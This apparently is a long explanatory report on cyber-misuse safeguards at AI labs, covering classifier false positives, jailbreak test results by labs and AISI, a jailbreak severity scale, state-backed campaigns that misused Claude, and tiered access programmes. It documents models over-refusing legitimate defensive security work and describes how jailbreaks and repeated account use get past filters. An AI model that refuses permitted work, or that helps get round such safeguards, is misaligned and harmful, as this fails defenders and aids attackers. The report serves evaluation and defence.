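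Under Anthropic's categories, Fable 5 should refuse to write the exploit the programmer asked for, but it may look for the flaw if other widely available models could find it too. This limit will therefore shift as competing models improve. Anthropic changed the rule for Fable 5.1. Anyone may use that model to search source code for flaws, but its filters block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. Attackers are more likely than defenders to have only the compiled form, but some defenders do too, such as a hospital that wants to check a device it has bought.

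Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company also blocks a band of probably benign requests, which it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin makes the classifier less likely to mistake a harmful request for a safe one. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request slightly past the filter will often unlock only something in the margin, such as routine bug-finding, and leave exploit-writing blocked.

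Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the extra blocks to frustrate users, but accepted them to offer the model's other abilities to everyone. In its launch post, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. In late June, it retrained a classifier in response to a reported bypass, and the retraining made the filters flag legitimate coding and debugging more often.

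Anthropic hands blocked cyber requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to make wrong blocks less disruptive. In Anthropic's own apps, this happens automatically unless the user turns it off. The user sees a notice, and the rest of the conversation stays with the weaker model unless they switch back. Switching back can trigger another block, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Developers who connect their own programs to Fable 5 have to set up the hand-over themselves.

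The hand-over helps mainly with requests inside the margin. Opus 4.8 could find out why the file server crashes, but according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Opus models also block exploitation work by default, so the programmer would probably get a diagnosis but no exploit. Fable 5.1's classifiers trigger so consistently on Anthropic's cyber tests that, according to the company, the model performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them.

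### Why most blocks fall on honest users

Even an accurate filter will mostly block legitimate requests if malicious ones are rare. In a hypothetical example, a lab receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 2% of the rest. The filter would block 99 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones, so only about 1 in 200 blocked requests would be malicious.

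The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many requests are malicious. If 1,000 of the million requests were malicious, about 1 flag in 21 would be correct. A lab that closed an account after every flag would still ban far more honest users than attackers, so it needs to check the account's history or have a person review the flag first. At a 2% error rate, an honest specialist who sends 50 security requests a day should expect one wrong block a day.

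A lab can choose to block a narrower or wider range of requests. The next table compares the two options, using made-up error rates and the same 100 malicious requests.

| Block line | Malicious requests caught | Honest requests flagged | Attacks stopped | Honest requests blocked | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 90% | 0.2% | 90 | about 2,000 | 1 in 23 |
| Original | 99% | 2% | 99 | about 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
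| Wider | 100% | 10% | 100 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Moving from the narrower line to the original one stops nine more attacks and blocks about 2,000 more honest requests for each one. Moving on to the wider line stops only one more attack and blocks another 80,000 honest requests. If each wrong block wasted ten minutes, honest users would lose more than 13,000 hours to stop that last attack. This could be worth it if the attack would have shut down a hospital network, but not if the attacker could get the same help from another model. If Opus 4.8, the weaker model that receives blocked requests, answers most of the wrongly blocked ones well enough, users lose less time and the lab can justify a wider margin.

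A lab can also improve the filter itself, for instance by adding a second check. Suppose the roughly 20,100 flagged requests in the original example go to a more careful classifier, which clears 95% of the honest ones and still blocks 98% of the malicious ones. The lab then stops 97 attacks and blocks about 1,000 honest requests, so about 1 in 11 blocked requests is malicious. The second check misses two more attacks but spares 19,000 honest requests, and the second classifier, which takes more compute, has to read only 2% of the traffic. Fable 5.1's probe and larger classifier divide the work in a similar way.

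### How much defensive work the filters block

Anthropic says that Fable 5 hands over to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of all sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so the rate of wrong ones must be lower. But the figure is an average over all users, most of whom are presumably not doing security work. The rate for a security team could be far above 5%, and Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" on cybersecurity tasks. Its billing rules also suggest that wrong blocks are more common in cybersecurity than in some other areas. When a filter blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it in biology and two other areas, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest, but not in cybersecurity.

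According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 blocks significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5. The company measured this on real cyber-related traffic from two older models. It used another language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, so the result depends on how well that model recognises defensive work. The burden on users can depend heavily on where a lab sets its filters. In biology, a single update in August cut the number of hand-overs by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

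Few independent measurements exist. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester called seconds0 gave Fable 5 sets of 15 multiple-choice questions. The filters blocked every question on high-school biology but none on computer security. The cyber filter may react more to practical work than to textbook knowledge, though 15 questions asked at a single point in time are weak evidence.

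*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, analysed how three models from 2024 answered 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, even though all of them served defence. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it), 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, and none of the requests to analyse logs. The study counted vague, generic answers as refusals, so the rate of outright refusals was lower. The models also predate today's classifiers, so the figures don't measure how often Fable 5 blocks such work.

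The study's most surprising result is that the models refused more often when students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were on the defending team or in an authorised competition, compared with 11.6% of requests without such statements. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements from refused requests, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, because a model that refuses once may answer on a second try. But the models may also have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign, because attackers often pose as security researchers. The problem is worse for AI agents that defend a network on their own, because their instructions will often say they have permission and they may have no way to rephrase a request after a refusal.

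Security workers describe similar problems with the newer filters. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that just asking Fable 5 for secure code led to a downgrade. Anthropic lists secure coding as benign, so by its own standard the downgrade was either a mistake or a side effect of the safety margin. Suiche suspected that the filter reacts to keywords.

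The study of older models suggests instead that they refused requests whose overall meaning resembled that of harmful ones. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on attack-related words and claims of permission scored only 0.57, while those based on a numerical representation of the request's overall meaning scored 0.83. If Fable 5's classifiers work the same way, avoiding a few words won't help defenders much, because they have to discuss attacks to stop them.

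Two other cases date from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced real-time cyber filters with Claude Opus 4.7. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer records changes to a project. The filter blocked the question as "violative cyber content". The newsletter AppSec Santa describes a blocked request to explain malicious code that attackers slipped into a password manager's command-line tool. Its author got a full answer to the same question that afternoon, after Anthropic verified his work. He still thought the block was right, because someone writing the malware could have asked the same thing.

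The labs acknowledge that their filters get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and might interrupt tasks with no obvious link to security. Both companies promise to reduce mistaken blocks as they refine their systems.

The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends Anthropic's choice on practical grounds: "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos. The alternative is Opus." In his view, the public would not have got the new model at all without strict filters, so being switched to Opus in 5% of sessions is better than using Opus all the time. This argument is strong for most customers but weaker for security specialists, because the filters send so much of their work to Opus anyway.

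Moussouris objects that strict filters slow down defenders while attackers turn to open-weight and foreign models. She argues that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos, so they are left with the weaker model. She wants to abolish only the filters that most often block defensive work or add heavily to computing costs. Her case depends on how many attackers the filters stop. If attackers can easily get past them or find an equally good model elsewhere, the filters mostly hinder defenders and give them little protection.

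## How often do the filters fail?

The labs first run their own tests to estimate how many attackers their filters stop. They collect jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to give what its safeguards should block), try them on a new model, and count how many work. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

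### What a refusal rate measures

OpenAI had other AI systems write the jailbreaks to get past earlier GPT models. It expects older models to do badly on them, so the gap between Sol and Astra partly reflects how OpenAI made the prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training, to test whether Astra had learned more than the particular attacks it trained on. Astra's score is also somewhat uncertain because of the size of the set, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%.

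Cyber was Astra's weakest subject in these tests. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the jailbreaks about biology and violence. Sol had done best on cyber and refused only 5.8% of the jailbreaks in one biology set. Progress may have been slower in cyber because many harmful requests there look like ordinary security work.

A model can also score well by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores may come from a general tendency to refuse, which also affects legitimate requests.

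All these figures describe the model alone, without the classifiers that check its work in the public product. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's classifiers separately, on a deliberately difficult set of conversations, and they caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases, compared with 94.8% in biology. If a jailbreak gets past Sol's refusals 41% of the time and past the classifiers 19.4% of the time, about 8% would get past both, assuming the two layers fail independently. The true figure could be quite different, because OpenAI used different test sets for the two layers and a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the classifiers.

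Anthropic ran a longer test on Claude Fable 5, in which an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get the model to carry out offensive tasks and could go back and try again when a filter blocked it. According to SC Media, the attacker succeeded in 5.4% of cases, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said most of the tasks were simple and some involved only encrypting files on a remote server. It also said it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed against the public system on more complex and realistic tasks.

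The two companies used different attackers and tasks, and OpenAI left its production filters out of the test, so the 5.4% and 8.5% figures don't establish that Fable 5 is safer than Astra.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Suppose an attacker has ten independent tries at getting past Astra's refusals, each with an 8.5% chance of success. Each try fails with probability 0.915, so all ten fail with probability 0.915¹⁰, or about 0.41. The attacker has about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. With 34 tries, that chance passes 95%. Against Sol, it would be 93% after only five tries.

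Real tries are not independent, which can help either defenders or attackers. Some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose half of them succeed 17% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 8.5%, but ten tries at a randomly chosen request now succeed in only 42% of cases, because repetition doesn't help with half the requests. However, attackers also learn from refusals and change their next attempt, which makes later tries more likely to work.

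OpenAI tests for this with attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. If the budget is ten attempts, for example, the model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all ten. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite unlike those OpenAI had used in training.

The calculation changes again if an attacker can lose their account after a failed attempt. OpenAI's monitoring can flag an account for closer review if, for example, its user repeatedly tries to chain exploits together. The company can then restrict or ban the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label each end user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

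The next table shows the chance of at least one success for made-up ban rates, assuming the same 8.5% chance per try, at most ten tries per account, and bans that take effect immediately.

| Chance of a ban after each failed try | One account | Five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 99% |
| 20% | 30% | 84% |
| 50% | 16% | 57% |

A 20% risk of a ban roughly halves the attacker's chance of success, but using five accounts more than makes up for it. Bans therefore work best when new accounts are hard to get, and they may still be too easy to get. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. A lab also can't simply ban people faster, because most of the users its filters flag are honest.

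### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

An attack usually needs more than one forbidden answer. Suppose an attacker needs five, and has a 59% chance of getting each one within ten tries. If every answer needs its own jailbreak, the chance of getting all five is 0.59⁵, or about 7%. If the first jailbreak that works also unlocks the other four answers, the chance is 59%.

Labs worry most about universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic defines as those that unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours. By its definitions, a narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a minor one mostly reaches only Fable 5's safety margin. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 as minor, including one found by Amazon's researchers. It knew of no universal jailbreak for the model, but expected people to find some narrow harmful ones. It thinks making any model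 completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

Some universal jailbreaks make the model less capable, and so are less useful to an attacker. OpenAI checks for this by running the jailbroken model on security tasks. The best universal jailbreak from its automated search on GPT-5.6 hardly weakened the model. With blocking switched off, OpenAI measured a success rate of 83.0% on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded in 10.0% of tasks at first, and in none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

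The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a widely used AI chip, or about 80 years. Outside testers still found further universal jailbreaks.

### What outside testers found

The UK's AISI has the longest public record of breaking these safeguards. Its *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that every frontier model AISI had tested could still be broken, although for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The UK government described the gain between model generations as roughly 40-fold. Davies attributed the gain to engineering work on safeguards. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak, and capability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Unlocking misuse in biology took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

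In spring 2026, AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks that require tools. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

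The tests of GPT-5.6 that summer went much the same way. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI tried again. OpenAI acknowledges that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

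Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the monitor that judged its requests, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Someone using the public product would probably need longer. But a state-backed group can spend far more than a few hours, and parts of the work no longer need a skilled person. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

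The next table sets these results beside the other outside tests of recent models.

| Model | Tester | Reported effort | Universal cyber jailbreak found? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours | Yes | OpenAI made updates; AISI could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Often hours per jailbreak, over several rounds | Yes, in every round | OpenAI worked to block the reported ones; AISI expected more |
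| GPT-5.6 | Four private organisations | More than a month | OpenAI gives no separate count | OpenAI says it dealt with all findings before launch |
| Fable 5 | Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No; two jailbreaks for specific tasks | No fix reported |
| Fable 5 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No figure given | None reported | Tested both the original and the strengthened filters |
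| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | No figure given | None that met OpenAI's criteria | Testing continues after release |

Fable 5 has the better results so far. The bug bounty, which paid people to find jailbreaks, produced only the two task-specific ones, according to SC Media's report on Anthropic's system card. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, also tested the filters. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but its account doesn't give the hours spent, the number of attempts or the success rates.

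Neither result shows that Fable 5 would withstand the attack that GPT-5.6 faced. Fable 5's thousand hours of testing were spread over many bounty hunters, while GPT-5.6 faced a small expert team that could see inside the safeguards and return after every fix. For a fair comparison, the same team would need to test both models with the same access and publish how long each took to break.

Astra's record has a similar gap. The jailbreak section of its system card lists no test by AISI or CAISI, and AISI's blog had no post on Astra's misuse filters by late October. OpenAI gave the private testers feedback from different stages of its safeguards, and they found no jailbreak that unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model capable enough for the jailbreak to count. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and the company says it has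 put fixes in place. Older cyber jailbreaks no longer led to working exploits on ExploitBench. AISI had broken the two previous models within hours, so a test by its team would be the best evidence of whether Astra is harder to jailbreak.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Counting jailbreaks gives equal weight to one that yields a routine bug report and one that yields a working attack on a bank. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

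| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works across many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | Already public or very easy to find |

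The rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0, however easy and well known the jailbreak is. Raters may raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it when a narrow or unreliable jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in very widely used software, or when the lab has no quick way to block the jailbreak.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and affected systems around the world. A model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell just before then would have given attackers something no other tool could. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today rates CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. The bypass that Amazon found would presumably also rate CJS-0, since Anthropic reports that weaker models could find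 the same flaws and write the same demonstration.

This makes the scale useful for deciding what to fix first, but a rating can quickly go out of date. A jailbreak that a researcher reports in confidence scores nothing for discoverability, but becomes more serious as soon as someone posts it online. A rating can also fall because a competitor has released a model with the same skill, even if the lab's filters haven't improved.

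The scale also allows labs to give narrower reassurances. In June, Anthropic said that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. If "critical" refers to the top level of the scale, the September statement would be true even if someone had found a jailbreak rated High.

The labs have not agreed on a common standard. In September OpenAI was working with other companies on a shared rating system, and in late November Anthropic still described the CJS scale on its page as an early draft. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it pays for round-the-clock monitoring of the channels where people report jailbreaks.

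### Attackers who got through

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had stopped an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation.

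Claude's trained refusals did not stop the group. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out how far it had spread, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the victims. Monitoring and account bans ended the campaign, but only after some of the break-ins had happened. Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. Outsiders could check little of this, because Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that security teams normally use to recognise an attack.

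Anthropic had described a similar sequence that August. A criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. After the thefts, Anthropic banned the accounts and built a new classifier to detect this kind of activity.

Both cases predate the real-time cyber filters Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026, so they are poor evidence of how today's filters would perform. They do show what the slower layers contribute, since a ban after ten days can still prevent the next twenty break-ins, though it comes too late for the first victims.

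A case made public in February 2026 is more worrying because outsiders revealed it. Gambit Security told Bloomberg that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies over roughly a month, beginning in December 2025. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken into their systems.

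Cases like these cannot show how often the filters fail, because the labs report only attackers whom they or someone else eventually caught. The reports leave out attackers who gave up after the filters refused a few requests, as well as those nobody noticed. A lab that reports 20 campaigns in a year might have had 40 if it detects half of them, or 200 if it detects a tenth. An increase in reported cases could mean more attacks or better detection.

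The classifier tests have the same blind spot. OpenAI takes some test conversations from cases its investigators have already found, and adds invented examples of misuse it has not seen in practice. The 80.6% detection rate for GPT-5.6 therefore applies to attacks OpenAI already knew about or could imagine.

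## Who gets the less restricted models, and how are they checked?

Defenders and attackers often send the same requests, so a lab that uses tiered access also considers who is asking. Users prove their identity, show that their work requires offensive cyber skills, and agree to monitoring. In return, the lab blocks fewer of their requests or gives them a model that isn't available to the public.

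In the earlier filter example, a hypothetical lab received 1,000,000 security requests, 100 of them malicious, and its filter blocked about 20,000 honest requests and missed one attack. Suppose the lab verifies the professionals who send 600,000 of these requests and turns off the filter for them. Suppose also that five of the malicious requests come from this group, perhaps through a stolen account. The lab now blocks only about 8,000 honest requests, but about six attacks get through.

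The trade-off looks much worse if attackers can easily pass the checks. If 50 of the malicious requests came from verified accounts, about half of all attacks would get through, possibly with help from a more capable model. But strict checks shut out some defenders the lab wants to help.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to have fewer requests blocked, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI expected other developers, including makers of open-weight models, to offer models with similar skills soon, and it wanted defenders to have its best tools first.

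In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs. OpenAI offered this model only to vetted users in the highest tiers.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a publicly known flaw in React, software that many websites use. When a user asks for a working exploit and instructions, ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When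 the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live web address, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and breaks into a test service.

The second request includes no proof that the user owns the target. OpenAI checked the user beforehand and relies on its terms of use and monitoring to keep each job legal.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. It trained the next version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to also be better at finding zero-days and combining exploits. When it released that model in August, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also split access into two tiers of Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak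 Red is for authorised attacks.

The two tiers loosen different safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login check or building a chain of exploits. Blue access barely raised the share of these that Sol completed, from 1.5% to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

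Only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped with one of OpenAI's example requests, which was for a program that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies. A penetration tester or a thief could use such a program.

The completion rates don't measure answer quality, and GPT-5.6-Cyber was not better at everything. It scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes shorter reports. Sol with Blue access also did best on ExploitBench under the standard step limit. Much of what Red users gained in August was therefore permission, and they gained extra skill only on certain tasks.

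The gap in skill may have grown since. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on reporting by CyberScoop, OpenAI says the model beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI gave the model to only a small number of approved customers at first because of its potential for misuse.

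The next table shows OpenAI's current rules for its main models.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No application needed | Individuals, organisations and governments | Organisations |
| Intended work | Secure coding, code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws and patches | Penetration testing, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research |
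| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

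These rules have made it harder for independent researchers to get less restricted models. In August, OpenAI said that approved individuals could get Red access, but its application process now accepts only organisations, although a few individuals have access as exceptions. A researcher who works alone can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but must use Astra with the same safeguards as the general public.

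The checks on individuals have also become stricter. OpenAI requires applicants for Blue to be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. Even after approval, the looser settings stay off until someone turns them on, for example with a switch in OpenAI's coding app. This makes it less likely that a routine task will run with weaker safeguards by accident.

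### From Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic began with partners it had chosen. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, in which twelve launch partners would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own important systems. The partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and invited open-source maintainers to apply through a separate programme.

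Anthropic gave members access and promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if some 50 organisations shared the credits equally. Each share would pay for around 100 searches like the one Anthropic ran on OpenBSD. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic promised a Cyber Verification Program through which other security professionals could apply for looser filters. The first version had one level of access and covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced it with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier.

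The table summarises the conditions Anthropic sets. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model without a person logging in.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
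| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Proof | Identity or business check; description of the work | The same, plus evidence of a working test team or firm | The same, plus authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security conditions | Multi-factor login and API keys replaced at least weekly; from 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant login and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
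| User limit | None by default for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule will catch few careful attackers, because they won't state their intent.

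Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Anthropic's rules don't specify which agency takes part or whether it can veto an applicant. Few organisations should need this tier, because Anthropic considers Defense Access sufficient for most companies that run critical infrastructure.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft received Mythos Preview as Glasswing partners, and they also offer Claude models to their cloud customers. Customers who seek access through one of these companies still have to link their cloud account to an Anthropic account and pass Anthropic's checks.

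### How a small testing firm applies

Suppose a penetration-testing firm with six testers has been in business for three years. It wants Claude to write exploits during tests that its clients have ordered, which requires Red Team Access. Anthropic's Team plan for small groups qualifies only for Defense Access, so the firm first needs a different kind of account. One of the firm's administrators then applies through an online portal and provides the firm's legal name, address and registration number, along with proof of their own identity.

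The firm must also show that it does this work. One piece of public evidence in its own name can be enough, such as a testing accreditation, membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or recent credit for a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A small firm with none of these can still meet this requirement if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, and employs at least two testers with recognised qualifications in offensive security. It must also supply a redacted contract, a redacted test report or a client reference from the past 12 months.

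This route lets in competent firms that are not well known. It would still exclude a firm founded eight months ago by two excellent testers, unless they had already earned one of the public proofs. The evidence is also a better guide to a firm's skill and standing than to its intentions, which no certificate can show.

The firm then attests that it meets the tier's security conditions. Anthropic gives inconsistent guidance on API keys. In the application instructions, it asks firms to replace them at least weekly, but in the set-up instructions it tells firms to turn them off. The firm should hear back within two weeks, although Anthropic warns that reviews are taking longer because of high demand. A firm that already qualifies for Defense Access gets that while it waits.

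By default, approval lets the firm use Claude only to test its own systems and to do independent research, such as looking for flaws in other companies' software through their bug bounty programs. The firm wants to test systems for clients, which needs a second application that Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The firm has to explain how the service works, name a security contact and have a company officer sign off. Clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and they may not give the model instructions or see its raw answers.

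Before anyone can start, an administrator has to set up a separate workspace and add the testers the firm named in its application. Every administrator counts towards the 75-user limit, and if the firm exceeds it, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under. If Anthropic met both targets, the firm could start its first client test after about three weeks. If Anthropic rejected the application, the firm could apply again after seven days.

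This is a lot of paperwork for six people, though a large bank would ask many of the same questions before giving a testing firm access to its network. The wait matters more when a client has just found an intruder and needs help that day, but Defense Access covers much of that work and has a two-day target.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and resale

The checks establish who the customer is at the time of approval, but a thief may take over the account later, as has happened to some of Anthropic's business customers. The labs therefore increasingly require phishing-resistant logins. A user can be tricked into typing a password or a texted code into a fake website, but a physical security key works only with the website it was registered for. OpenAI's account protection for individual Daybreak users also disables passwords and the usual account recovery by email.

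Someone who steals an API key can use the model without logging in. Replacing keys every week limits how long a stolen key works, but the best models can write a serious exploit within a day or two. OpenAI protects GPT-6 Cyber more effectively by accepting requests only from approved network addresses, so a thief would also have to break into the customer's network. Neither measure helps much if malware is already running on an approved user's computer.

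Honest companies can also employ dishonest people. Suppose that one approved user in a thousand misuses the access or loses control of it each year. If 50 organisations each had 25 users, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 71%. With 100 organisations of 75 users each, the chance would exceed 99.9%, and the lab should expect seven or eight cases. User limits and background checks reduce the risk, but a lab running any large programme has to assume that someone will misuse it, and so needs to watch what approved users do as well.

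Monitoring has gaps too. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, doesn't yet let Anthropic's staff review conversations that an automated system has flagged. Anthropic therefore offers its verification programme there only to organisations it has already exempted from data retention. Anthropic will find it harder to notice if someone steals one of these customers' accounts, though the customers themselves may be very trustworthy. GPT-6 Cyber customers who don't want OpenAI to store their data must set up a separate system called Private Safety Processing.

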